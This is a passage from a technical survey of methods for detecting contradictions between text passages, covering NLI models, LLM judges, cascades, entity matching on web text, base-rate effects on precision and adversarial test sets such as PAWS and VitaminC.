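| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
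|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| D4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages the results: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. The 0.04 also shows which sentence lacks support. To rely less on single high scores, a second version counts how many of each column's scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges, then applies a learned weight to each count. The simpler version reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, and the second reached 74.4%.

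Splitting helped some models much more than others. With an NLI model trained only on MultiNLI, it raised the simpler version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting. Some of the weakness on long texts therefore seems to come from the training data rather than their length.

SummaC looks for missing support, so averaging makes sense. Two passages contradict each other if even one pair of claims does, and an average can hide that pair. Suppose one passage consists of P1 and "It is 210 metres long", and another consists of "The Harwick Bridge has two lanes" and P3. An NLI model might give these contradiction scores:

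| | "The Harwick Bridge has two lanes" | P3 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| "It is 210 metres long" | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.225 and the maximum is 0.81, so only the maximum exceeds a threshold of 0.5 and flags the conflict. But a single wrong score can push the maximum over the threshold. Two passages of eight sentences each form 64 sentence pairs. If the model wrongly scored 1% of harmless sentence pairs above the threshold, and its errors were independent, using the maximum would flag about 47% of harmless passage pairs (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

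Schuster and colleagues check one claim against a long document in a similar way. They find the sentence with the highest entailment score and the one with the highest contradiction score. If neither score exceeds 0.5, the label is neutral. Otherwise, the higher score determines the label. For short claims and documents longer than 512 tokens, this method had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.21 for feeding in the whole document.

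They also tried a second pass, which lets the model compare the few most supportive and most contradictory sentences by joining them into one short text and running the model on it again. On a set of contracts, this raised the F1 for contradictions from 0.26 to 0.40 for a model with no training on contracts.

If there is no particular claim to check, their algorithm treats each sentence in a group of documents as the claim in turn. It compares the sentence with every sentence in the other documents and keeps the highest contradiction score from each document. The paper's text describes averaging these scores, while its pseudocode takes the maximum. Averaging favours sentences that many documents contradict, whereas with the maximum, one contradicting document is enough to give a sentence a high score.

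To test the method, the researchers took Wikipedia introductions on one topic in up to 11 languages, machine-translated them into English and altered one sentence in the English original. The algorithm ranked the altered sentence first in 68% of 824 cases, against 17% for a random ranking. It also found an existing error in the French article on *Dracula*, which had contradicted the others about Bram Stoker's nationality for five years. Another top-ranked sentence, from the Chinese article on Big Ben, was probably just a bad translation.

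Splitting can also remove information that a comparison needs. If P2 read "Builders completed the bridge in 1931. It carried its first cars the following spring", the second sentence alone would not show which spring. Two-sentence blocks would keep the year, and Laban and colleagues found that they worked about as well as single sentences.

### Models that test for support

Factual-consistency models such as AlignScore and MiniCheck estimate whether one text contains all the factual information in another. Developers built them to check generated text against its source, where any unsupported detail is a fault. A conflict detector that uses one of these models treats low support as a conflict, which merges the neutral and contradiction labels used in NLI.

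That is a poor fit for passages by different authors, because each usually includes details the other lacks. P1 doesn't support P2, because it doesn't mention when the builders finished the bridge. P2 doesn't fully support P1 either, because it gives the season of the opening but not the month. The two passages would therefore fail the test in both directions, even though they agree. P1 and P3, which do conflict, would fail too, so a low score wouldn't distinguish a conflict from missing details.

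When Cheng and colleagues changed only the answer in a passage, AlignScore missed more of the conflicts than it did between independently written passages. Most of the NLI models and LLM judges they tested did better on the near-identical pairs. They suspect this is because AlignScore breaks texts into parts and scores each one. A single altered sentence could then count for little beside all the sentences that match. Old and new versions of a policy document often differ in this way.

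### Claim extraction and pair alignment

Before comparing passages, software can rewrite each one as a list of claims that make sense by themselves. P2 would become "The Harwick Bridge was completed in 1931" and "The Harwick Bridge carried its first cars in spring 1932". The software then aligns the second claim with P1's claim about the opening and finds that they agree. P3 would become a claim that cars first crossed the bridge after 1945, which the software can align with the same P1 claim and flag as a conflict.

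All of this depends on the extraction. The model has to identify the river crossing as the bridge and work out which spring the passage means. If it wrote "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931" instead, the comparison would report a conflict, and later steps could catch the mistake only if they also used the original text.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looks for contradictions within website privacy policies. Three language models extract claims and label each one by type (commitment or practice), subject, aspect, scope and qualifiers. Software pairs commitments with practices, discards pairs whose labels don't fit together or whose wording is too dissimilar, and screens the rest with an NLI model. Three LLM judges then vote on the remaining pairs.

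In one typical pair, a company promises not to sell personal information but also states that it discloses identifiers to advertising partners. Brackin calls this a pragmatic contradiction, because both statements may be literally true while the practice undermines the impression the promise gives. This category is broader than claims that cannot both be true.

Each filter saves work but can discard real conflicts. In a later run on 123 policies, the panel confirmed at least one contradiction for 13.0% of companies with the similarity filter on and for 20.3% when Brackin removed it. No human experts checked the panel's verdicts, so some of the additional cases may be false alarms. But the panel confirmed pairs below the similarity threshold at a similar rate to pairs above it, which suggests that the threshold was a poor predictor of contradiction.

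### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training on labelled pairs, so its prompt has to define what counts as a conflict. Zahweh and colleagues tell their main judge to find claims about the same entity, measure and period before deciding whether those claims disagree. They also give it eight worked examples, covering direct contradictions, complementary details and cases where it is unclear whether two names refer to the same thing. The judge returns a verdict, a confidence score and a reason.

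When the judge missed a conflict between PDF passages, the two texts were typically identical apart from one name or number. In its reasons, the judge identified the difference but treated it as immaterial. A prompt should therefore specify which differences matter, including a changed name or number for most factual questions.

A judge also needs enough of the surrounding text. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions between clauses in workplace policies. It counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no course of action can satisfy both. A rule for permanent staff and a different rule for temporary staff therefore don't conflict. But a single clause may not specify which staff it covers, and an exception may come one clause later.

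One study tested language models as judges on a local government's policies, into which 100 contradictions had been inserted. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses being compared, it found 81 of the contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on either side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Phi-4, a smaller model, depended on context much more. Adding context cut its false alarms from 214 to 9, but also reduced the number of contradictions it found from 92 to 65.

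Instead of judging passages in pairs, a detector can take them all in one prompt, which also lets it detect conflicts among three passages. Gokul and colleagues asked models, "Do the documents contain conflicting information? Answer yes or no," without defining a conflict. The models raised few false alarms but missed many contradictions.

Sami and colleagues found the opposite when they gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick a whole policy document and asked for every internal contradiction. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A model asked for a list is likely to name many candidates, each of which can be wrong, while a model asked a yes-or-no question can raise only one false alarm per set. Also, 63% of Gokul and colleagues' sets contained a contradiction, so always answering "yes" would have given a precision of 63%.

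A prompting technique that helps one model can hurt another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the Claude 3 models in Gokul and colleagues' test but cut the recall of Llama 3.3 70B from 54% to 20%. Splitting the decision into smaller questions can also hurt performance. When Khatri and colleagues replaced one question about the type of conflict with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the results differ and whether they could all be correct, accuracy fell for all 11 models they tried. A revised way of combining the answers did no better than the single question.

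### NLI models compared with LLM judges

Recent tests on legal and administrative text favour LLM judges. *LegalWiz* (2025), which generates legal documents containing contradictions, reports these results for contradictions between documents.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model only | 16.0% | 66.7% | 25.9% |
| LLM judge only | 31.9% | 88.2% | 46.9% |

A hybrid of the two reached an F1 of 70.9%. In Sami and colleagues' test, the NLI model DeBERTa-v3-base had an F1 of 61% on the local-government policies and 47% on a university's policies, while GPT-5.1 had 84% and 87%. DeBERTa missed almost all contradictions about deadlines or about who has authority to decide.

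Part of that gap comes from context, because the NLI model was given only the two clauses. Without the surrounding text, GPT-5.1 scored 77% on the first collection and 71% on the second. Context therefore accounts for about 7 of the 23 points between the two detectors on the first collection and 16 of the 40 on the second.

Training data is another likely factor. Brackin cites an NLI model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI that scored only 66% on a task about statutes, although such models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. Sami and colleagues did not train their NLI model on policies, but such domain training can help. When Schuster and colleagues added contracts to their model's training data, its F1 for contradictions in contracts rose from 0.26 to 0.52. It is still unclear whether a small NLI model trained on an organisation's own documents could match a current LLM judge. On short generated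 passages about general knowledge, Cheng and colleagues' largest NLI model had a higher F1 than GPT-4, the strongest OpenAI model in their 2024 test.

The distinction is also becoming less clear because researchers now prompt language models to assign NLI labels. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses Gemma-4-31B-it this way to test whether an added explanation makes two contradictory sentences compatible. For P1 and P3, such an explanation might be "Until 1946, the bridge was open only to trams and pedestrians".

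### The order of the texts

If one passage contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Entailment doesn't always hold in both directions. For example, "The bridge opened in May 1932" entails "The bridge opened in 1932", but not the reverse. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) uses this difference to test NLI models. When the two texts change places, a sound model should be about as accurate as before on contradictory and neutral pairs, but less accurate on pairs labelled as entailment.

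Many detectors can change their verdict when the two passages are swapped. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about one in ten of the contradiction verdicts that language models gave on pairs of mathematical sentences didn't hold when the sentences were swapped. Cheng and colleagues found most of their detectors sensitive to order, so they ran each pair both ways and averaged the performance scores. A working system can average the contradiction scores from both orders, which doubles the computation. In Wang and colleagues' embedding classifier, swapping the passages leaves the difference and product of u and v unchanged but exchanges u and v themselves, so the verdict can still change. Simple rules that compare two names or dates give the same verdict in either order.

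Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results for each query and found that the predicted type of conflict changed for 5% to 42% of queries, depending on the model. Some of this variation was random, since some models gave different answers even when the input was unchanged. Overall accuracy usually stayed about the same, because the shuffle corrected roughly as many answers as it made wrong. The distance between passages can also matter. In Gokul and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 percentage points more accurate when the two contradictory documents were far apart than when they were close together. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 0.7 points.

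### Cost and cascades

Suppose a search returns five passages of eight sentences each. Checking them in one order requires roughly the following work.

| Detector | Work for one question |
|---|---|
| Entity matching | 5 runs of an entity recogniser, 10 comparisons of lists |
| Embedding classifier | 5 runs of an embedding model, 10 of a very small network |
| NLI on whole passages | 10 runs of an NLI model |
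| NLI on sentence pairs | 640 runs of an NLI model |
| Factual-consistency model | 20 checks, because support has a direction |
| Claim extraction | 5 calls to a language model, plus the claim comparisons |
| LLM judge on pairs | 10 calls to a language model |
| LLM judge on the whole set | 1 longer call |

The 640 NLI runs are quicker than they sound, because the inputs are short and a graphics processor can handle many at once. Laban and colleagues' simpler method still processed 435 documents a minute, though that was about one-fourteenth the speed of running an NLI model on whole texts. A system can also extract claims when it first stores a document, so users don't have to wait for that step.

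Wang and colleagues combine a small classifier and a language model in a cascade. The classifier checks every pair of passages, and the language model checks only the pairs where the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. If the classifier uses *a* units of compute per pair, the language model uses *b*, and a share *f* of pairs reaches the language model, the average compute per pair is *a* + *fb*.

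Khatri and colleagues built cascades to name the type of conflict, using Jev 1.13 and ten similar typed decision models. Some models were free, and the rest cost $0.04 to $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each cascade sent Gemini the quarter of queries its model was least confident about. For 8 of the 11 models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every query, at 25% to 37% of the cost. Gemini alone was right only 70% of the time.

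A cascade works only if the first detector is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was among the more accurate decision models, but its cascade reached 67.0%, no better than the 67.2% expected from sending a random quarter of queries to the second detector. When Sami and colleagues used a cascade to recheck their judge's low-confidence verdicts, F1 was almost unchanged on the local-government policies but fell from 87% to 67% on the university's. Confident errors never reach the second detector, so if the first one labels P1 and P2 contradictory with high confidence because of 1931 and 1932, the false alarm stands.

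## Entity matching tested on web text

Ritter and colleagues tested a version of entity matching on ordinary web pages, where nobody had written or chosen the sentences to contradict each other. Their system, AuContraire, looked for statements that gave different values for the same subject and relation, such as two birthplaces for one name. The team then labelled thousands of these mismatches by hand to see how many were real contradictions.

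### Collecting the mismatches

AuContraire starts from the output of TextRunner, a program that turns sentences into triples of a subject, a relation phrase and a value. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" becomes was_born_in(Mozart, Salzburg). TextRunner takes the relation phrases from the sentences, so it doesn't need a list of relations in advance. The researchers ran it on 117 million web pages and kept the 1,000 most frequent relation phrases, which gave them 1.2 million triples.

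Triples are easy to compare because any two with the same subject and relation can be paired. But they lose information, and the researchers accepted that a triple might omit a date or the fact that a sentence was hypothetical.

Different values indicate conflict only if the relation is functional. Nobody had a list of the functional relations on the web, so AuContraire estimates which relations are functional from counts like these.

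| Subject and relation | Values found | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart was born in | Salzburg 66, Germany 3, Vienna 1 | 94% |
| John Adams was born in | Braintree 12, Quincy 10, Worcester 8 | 40% |
| Mozart lived in | Vienna 20, Prague 13, Salzburg 5 | 53% |

If a relation is functional, meaning each person has only one value for it, and the name belongs to one person, most pages should give the same value, as they do for Mozart's birthplace. The homes they give for him vary because he had several. But the birthplaces given for John Adams vary even more, which Ritter and colleagues attribute to different people sharing the name. Pages may also differ because the US president John Adams was born in a part of Braintree that later became Quincy.

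### Estimating relations and names together

A spread of values can mean that the relation isn't functional or that the name is ambiguous, and a single set of counts can't show which. AuContraire therefore estimates both properties across the whole collection. Let θ_R be the probability that relation R is functional, and θ_x the probability that name x refers to only one entity. For each name and relation, the system also calculates q(R, x), the probability that R is functional for x and that x is unambiguous, given the counts. This probability is high when one value dominates to the extent expected from TextRunner's error rate. Starting from random values of θ, the system repeats two steps:

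θ_R = Σ_x q(R, x) θ_x / Σ_x θ_x

θ_x = Σ_R q(R, x) θ_R / Σ_R θ_R

The formula for θ_R averages the evidence about a relation over all names, giving less weight to names that seem ambiguous. The formula for θ_x averages the evidence about a name over all relations, giving less weight to relations that don't seem functional.

Suppose q is 0.95 for Mozart's birthplace and 0.10 for John Adams's. With equal weights, "was born in" would score 0.525. But if pages also give Adams several places of death, his weight falls. With weights of 0.9 for Mozart and 0.2 for Adams, the score rises to (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.80.

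The estimates settled after five rounds. The researchers measured the benefit by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The alternating method raised this area by 19% for finding functional relations and by 31% for finding unambiguous names, compared with giving every name and relation the same weight.

The 20 highest-scoring relations went on to the next stage. They included "was born in", "died in" and "was founded by", and 15 of the 20 really were functional.

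### How many mismatches were contradictions

These 20 relations produced about 6,000 sets of triples in which one subject had more than one value. The researchers labelled a tenth of them, leaving out any set with more than 20 values because the subject's name was almost certainly ambiguous. That left 567 sets, or 8,844 pairs. They read the original sentences for each pair and, when these weren't clear enough, checked the source pages, Wikipedia and search results.

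Only 110 of the 8,844 pairs (1.2%) were genuine contradictions. Software that flagged every mismatch would have raised about 79 false alarms for each genuine contradiction, even though AuContraire had limited the comparison to relations that were probably functional.

The 1.2% also depends on counting by pair. A set with 20 values forms 190 pairs, as many as 190 sets with two values each, and sets with many values are the most likely to involve several people who share a name. Contradictions may look more common when counted by set, because the 110 contradictory pairs could come from as many as 110 of the 567 sets, or 19%. A system that raised one warning per subject could therefore be right much more often than 1.2% of the time, but at least four in five of its warnings would still be wrong.

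### Why compatible statements look contradictory

Many false alarms come from shared names. For example, one John Smith was born in 1883 and another in 1997. AuContraire treats a name as probably ambiguous if it has different values for several functional relations, since one person is unlikely to have two birthplaces, two dates of death and two burial sites.

**Part-whole places** cause trouble because pages describe a location at different levels of detail. Alan Turing was born in London and in England. AuContraire gives such a pair an almost zero probability of contradiction, but only if it detects that London is in England. To do this, it used WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a gazetteer, a list of places. The gazetteer contained only 41% of the places in the data and often matched a place to a different one with the same name.

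**Synonyms** are different strings for the same value. Some pages give George Bush's wife as "Laura Bush" and others as "Mrs. Bush". The system looks for synonyms in WordNet and in a list learned from web text, and measures how similar the two strings are.

**Argument types** matter because one phrase can introduce different kinds of information. A person can be born in 1756 and in Salzburg without contradiction, since one value is a date and the other a place. AuContraire labels each value as a person, location, date or other, and discards pairs whose labels differ.

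*Identifying Functional Relations in Web Text* (Lin, Mausam and Etzioni, 2010) added several causes from a larger collection of 500 million pages. A vague value can refer to a specific one, as when one page says George Washington was born in "a town" and another names the town. A relation phrase can have two senses, as in "weighs 80 kilos" and "weighs his options". Whether a relation is functional can also depend on the type of value, since a book is published in one year but can be published in many languages.

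The Leibniz program estimates functionality separately for each type of value, using lists of cities, years and so on from Freebase, a public database of entities. For relations with too little matching data, it uses the overall pattern of counts instead. On AuContraire's own relations, Leibniz raised the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying functional relations from 0.61 to 0.88.

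That improves the choice of relations, but it doesn't help identify which John Smith a page refers to. Leibniz leaves out names that match several people in Freebase. This is reasonable for estimating a general property of a relation, because plenty of other names remain. A conflict detector that did the same would skip some of the passages it should check.

### What the filters achieved

AuContraire combines its clues by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each and outputs the probability that a pair is a genuine contradiction. At the threshold with the best F1, recall was 29% and precision 48%. The data contained 110 real contradictions, so there were about 32 correct alarms and 35 false ones. Ritter and colleagues sorted the false alarms by cause, and their percentages correspond to the following numbers of pairs.

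| Cause | Share of false alarms | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | 49% | 17 |
| Missing knowledge that one place is part of another | 34% | 12 |
| Missing synonyms | 14% | 5 |
| Extraction errors | 3% | 1 |

Nearly all the errors came from too little knowledge about people, places and words, though the exact shares are uncertain with only 35 cases. Only one error came from TextRunner misreading a sentence. Mismatched types don't appear in the table, presumably because the type check had already removed those pairs. When the researchers switched off one source of knowledge at a time, performance fell most without the type check.

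They also built a balanced test, in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions. The system reached 92% precision at 51% recall on this test, and 62% precision at only 19% recall on the natural mix of web pairs. Earlier research had mostly used hand-picked collections with a similar balance, so its scores were a poor guide to how a detector would perform on the web.

### The base rate and precision

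The base rate is the share of compared pairs that really contradict each other. Suppose a detector compares N pairs with a base rate of p. There are Np real contradictions, and the detector flags a share r of them, which is its recall. It also flags a share f of the N(1 − p) harmless pairs, which is its false-alarm rate. It therefore raises Nrp correct alarms and Nf(1 − p) false ones. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

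precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Twenty passages form 190 pairs. The table gives the expected numbers of pairs for a fairly good detector with r = 0.85 and f = 0.05.

| Base rate | Real contradictions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 80.8 | 4.8 | 94% |
| 10% | 19 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 65% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but at a base rate of 1% it raises nearly six false alarms for each correct one. To reach 90% precision at that base rate without losing recall, it would have to flag only about one harmless pair in a thousand, instead of one in 20. Comparing fewer passages reduces the number of alarms but not the proportion that are wrong. With five passages, or 10 pairs, the detector would raise about one false alarm for every two questions, while a real contradiction would occur about once in ten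 questions.

The formula also explains much of the gap in AuContraire's results. A precision of 92% at 51% recall on balanced data implies a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. At that rate, precision on the web pairs would be about 13%. Reaching 62% required a stricter threshold that flagged only about 0.15% of the harmless pairs, which reduced recall to 19%.

A detector's f depends on the pairs it is tested on. Adding thousands of unrelated pairs lowers the base rate, but it also lowers f, because a detector can easily dismiss most of those pairs. The calculation is reliable only if r and f are measured on the same kind of pairs that the system will compare.

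### How far the 1.2% applies

AuContraire compared statements from across the web that shared a name. A RAG system compares passages retrieved for one question, and a search for "When was Alan Turing born?" mostly returns pages about the same Alan Turing. The base rate of contradictions among these passages may well be higher than 1.2%, especially for disputed or fast-changing subjects. Measuring it requires labeling a random sample of the pairs the system actually compares. The sample has to be large, because 500 pairs at a base rate of 1% would contain only about five contradictions.

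The 20 relations also cover a narrow range of facts, such as births, deaths and the founding of organisations. The result doesn't directly apply to policy rules or medical findings, where a conflict often depends on conditions and exceptions.

Recall also has a narrower meaning here. AuContraire never compares "was born in Salzburg" with "is a native of Vienna", because the relation phrases differ, so the 29% is a share of the 110 contradictions found among matching triples. That total excludes contradictions with different wording.

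The tools date from 2008. A current language model can identify London as part of England and renal failure as kidney failure, so many of the errors from missing synonyms and place knowledge should now be avoidable. Ambiguous names are harder to resolve because the passage often doesn't contain enough information to tell what they refer to.

### Entity linking as a remedy

Entity linking, also called entity disambiguation, matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, so software can compare identifiers instead of strings. Perfect linking of the subjects would have removed the 17 false alarms due to ambiguous names in AuContraire's error sample and raised precision from 48% to 64%. Linking the values as well, and checking whether one place contains another, could have removed another 17 and brought precision to about 97%. Recall would have stayed at 29% unless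 the researchers also lowered the threshold.

Real entity linkers make mistakes. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step method in which a search lists up to 16 candidate entries and a language model picks one or answers that none fits. With GPT-5.4-mini and the best search method, the average F1 over nine datasets was 88.5%. F1 was 97.8% for obscure names with little ambiguity, but 83.8% for names that were the same as or similar to a more famous entity's. With a BM25 keyword search, F1 for this second group fell to 74.8%.

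Some of the mistakes would cause false conflicts. In news reports about football matches, the model repeatedly linked "England" to the country, although the national team was among the candidates. It also linked a mention of the 1996 Asian Cup to the page for the tournament in general. If it did the same with a report on another year's tournament, the two different winners would look like a contradiction.

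A linking error can also hide a conflict if two passages about one person get different identifiers. But if both passages get the same wrong identifier, they can still be compared. The accuracy of conflict detection therefore can't be inferred directly from the linking F1 of 88.5%.

Chunking makes linking harder. *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025) lists short snippets among the difficult cases, because "Ireland" could mean the country or its national team if the surrounding text is missing. A linker can decline to answer when it is unsure, but language models often don't. When the right entry was missing from the BM25 candidates, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered "none" in only 45% of cases on average and picked a wrong entry in the rest.

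The knowledge base may also lack the right entry for a name. Polat and colleagues did not test such cases, which are common outside encyclopaedic subjects. For example, most of a company's employees and projects have no Wikipedia page.

In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) worked without an existing list. They used GPT-5.1 to generate 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. They gave each entity an identifier and a short description, and used GPT-5-mini to decide whether a new mention matched an existing entity. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, the structured database related to Wikipedia.

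Using names as identifiers would have mixed up 131,990 entities that share 41,275 labels, including 309 called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1". Relying on names produced a eurozone with 365 members, compared with 30 in the version with identifiers. The real number is 21, and the version with identifiers exceeded it partly because it sometimes treated a country and its government as separate members.

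The researchers checked samples of the model's decisions by hand. When it treated two mentions with the same name as one entity, it was right in 98 of 100 cases. When it merged mentions with different names, it was right in 91 of 100. All 100 pairs of same-named entities that it kept apart were distinct. The statements came from the model's own knowledge, and documents by many authors may be harder. Even a few wrong merges matter when real contradictions are rare, because each one can make facts about two different entities look like a contradiction. Language-model systems that search Wikipedia for contradictions still mix up people who share a name.

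Linking also leaves some causes of false alarms untouched, because it doesn't show whether two claims cover the same time and scope.

### Current systems that use mismatches

Graph RAG systems, which extract triples from documents and search the resulting network, still commonly flag a conflict when values differ. In *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent looks for stored triples that resemble a new triple or match its structure. Its prompt defines a "mutual conflict" as triples that share a subject and relation but have different values, when the relation allows only one value. Two different holders of a post such as president are a definite conflict only if their dates overlap, and a suspected conflict if the dates are missing. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) uses similar rules for groups of triples.

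These conditions deal with several of AuContraire's false alarms, but the labels can be misleading. Wu and colleagues classify birthplaces of "Shanghai" and "China" as a "granularity conflict", although both are correct. Their system keeps both facts by changing the relations to "born_city" and "born_country", but a count of the conflicts it labels would still include pairs that agree.

In one of their examples, two documents give Newton's birth year as 1643 and 1645. The system returns to the source passages and keeps 1643. Real documents are more likely to give 1642 and 1643, and both can be right, because he was born on 25 December 1642 in the calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 in the modern one. A rule that allows one birth year per person would make the system discard a correct year.

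Removing the conflict-resolution step lowered the system's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, from 69.4% to 66.95%. The step seems to help, but it also merges duplicate triples. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the flagged conflicts were real.

Agent memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations or tasks, relies on similar comparisons. *AMA* (2026) updates a memory if a new message about the same entity or event gives a different state, time, quantity or outcome. *D-SMART* (2025), which checks dialogue for consistency, uses a prompt that explicitly exempts relations that allow several values, such as a person's children, hobbies and employers. The prompt also exempts different names for one entity and different ways of expressing one fact. AuContraire tried to learn much the same distinctions from counts and dictionaries.

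Matching by attribute works best when the system controls the names. *LatticeMind* (2026) files each claim about the state of software under a fixed key and compares it with the current value for that key. A key for the port number of a particular server would refer to one thing and allow one value at a time, so a mismatch would be strong evidence that something had changed or that one claim was wrong. The system marks the losing claim as superseded or contested instead of deleting it, and it calls a language model only when the strength and age of the evidence don't settle the conflict.

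Even with well-defined fields, the order of processing can cause a system to miss contradictions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in operation. MemClaw can store each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and it rejects new entries that are nearly identical to existing ones. This filter runs before the contradiction detector, and it blocked some contradictory updates from reaching the detector. Such a filter probably treats a sentence with one changed value as a copy, for the same reason that contradicting passages lie close together in similarity search.

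A mismatch also doesn't determine what the system should do next. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a newer state that replaces an older one, a correction of a mistake, and two values that hold in different contexts. It warns against keeping the newest value in all three cases. *MemConflict* (2026) tests memory systems on values that each apply under a different condition, and includes distractors that are true of someone other than the user.

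Some systems skip the attribute comparison. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses embedding similarity to find the stored memories closest to a new one, then has a language model check whether each contradicts it. This can catch conflicts between facts with different relations, as long as the search retrieves the stored fact.

*STALE* (2026) is a test built partly around such cases. A user might first mention living in Portland and later describe a local climate and pests that don't occur there. The later message doesn't mention a home address, so software has no second value to compare with "Portland". To detect that the stored address is out of date, the system has to infer a location from the climate and pests.

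## Tests that separate wording from disagreement

Entity matching relies on wording by design, and a trained classifier can learn to do the same if some feature of the wording usually goes with the right label in its training data. An ordinary test won't reveal this, because the feature usually predicts the right label there too. Researchers have therefore built tests that keep the words and change the meaning, hide one of the two texts, or keep a name and change the person it refers to. Most of the scores below are for models from before 2025 and are out of date, but the shortcuts behind them can still get into new training data and tests.

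### Same words, different meaning

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a set of 108,463 sentence pairs with this kind of overlap. Their software labelled each word by its part of speech, or by type if it was a name. It then swapped words with the same label, such as two places or two adjectives, and kept the result only if a language model rated it almost as natural as the original. Swaps usually change the meaning, so the team also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back to get paraphrases. Five people judged each pair.

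PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words, labels each pair only as a paraphrase or not, so its labels don't show which pairs contradict each other. In one pair, the first sentence puts a ship in Rio de Janeiro on 1 August and in Penang on 31 October, and the second swaps the ports. The sentences contradict each other, but software that compares lists of names and dates would find nothing to flag because the lists are identical. The phrases "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" are not paraphrases, but they don't contradict each other.

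The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on pairs of questions from the website Quora. It was right on 90.5% of other Quora pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Calling every one of those PAWS pairs a paraphrase would have scored nearly as well, since about 31% of them are. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS score to 85.0% without lowering its score on ordinary Quora pairs. BERT could evidently learn that word order matters, but the original data had few examples that showed this. Only about 1,000 of some 400,000 Quora pairs had the same words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases.

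A PAWS score doesn't show how many errors a detector will make in use, because it doesn't account for how common pairs with the same words but different meanings are. About 200 of the 400,000 Quora pairs (0.05%) were of this kind, so failing on all of them would barely affect overall accuracy. They may be much more common among retrieved passages, since similarity search tends to return old and new versions of the same document together.

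*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) takes the opposite approach to *PAWS* by collecting sentences that mean the same thing but share as few words as possible.

### Small edits that change a fact

Most of the changes in VitaminC come from real Wikipedia edits. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) had annotators compare 304,671 sentences before and after a revision, and 35% of the revisions changed a fact. One edit reversed only the order of "more than 7,100 deaths" and "around 79,000 recoveries" in a sentence about COVID-19. Another changed a fact by raising the sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million.

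For each factual edit, annotators wrote claims that one version of the text supports and the other refutes, such as a claim that Prius sales were below 5 million. They were told to avoid copying exact figures where possible, so that word overlap wouldn't reveal which version supports the claim. Cheng and colleagues used a similar design, with passages that differ only in the answer.

A sound classifier should change its verdict when the evidence changes. "Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence" tests this by pairing claims from FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset, with contrasting evidence. A classifier trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Adding the paper's VitaminC dataset to the training raised this to 86%, and a larger version of the same model improved from 65% to 91%.

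These labels compare a claim with a sentence, not the old sentence with the new one. Many edits only update a figure, so both versions may have been correct when written. In the Prius edit, the lower figure covers sales through September 2014 and the higher one covers sales through July 2014. Figures for different dates are normally compatible, but a running total can't fall, so these two conflict.

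The team also tested whether a classifier trained on PAWS could pick out the factual revisions. Its F1 on PAWS was 93.4%, but its area under the curve on the revisions was only 0.722. Measuring how much of the sentence had changed did almost as well, at 0.713, while a classifier trained on VitaminC reached 0.920. Training on swapped words hadn't taught the PAWS classifier to recognize changed facts, so a good score on one such test doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

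### Word overlap as a sign of agreement

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" uses the same words and doesn't entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models labelled both pairs as entailment because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. They generated 30,000 such pairs from templates, half of them entailments, and called the test HANS.

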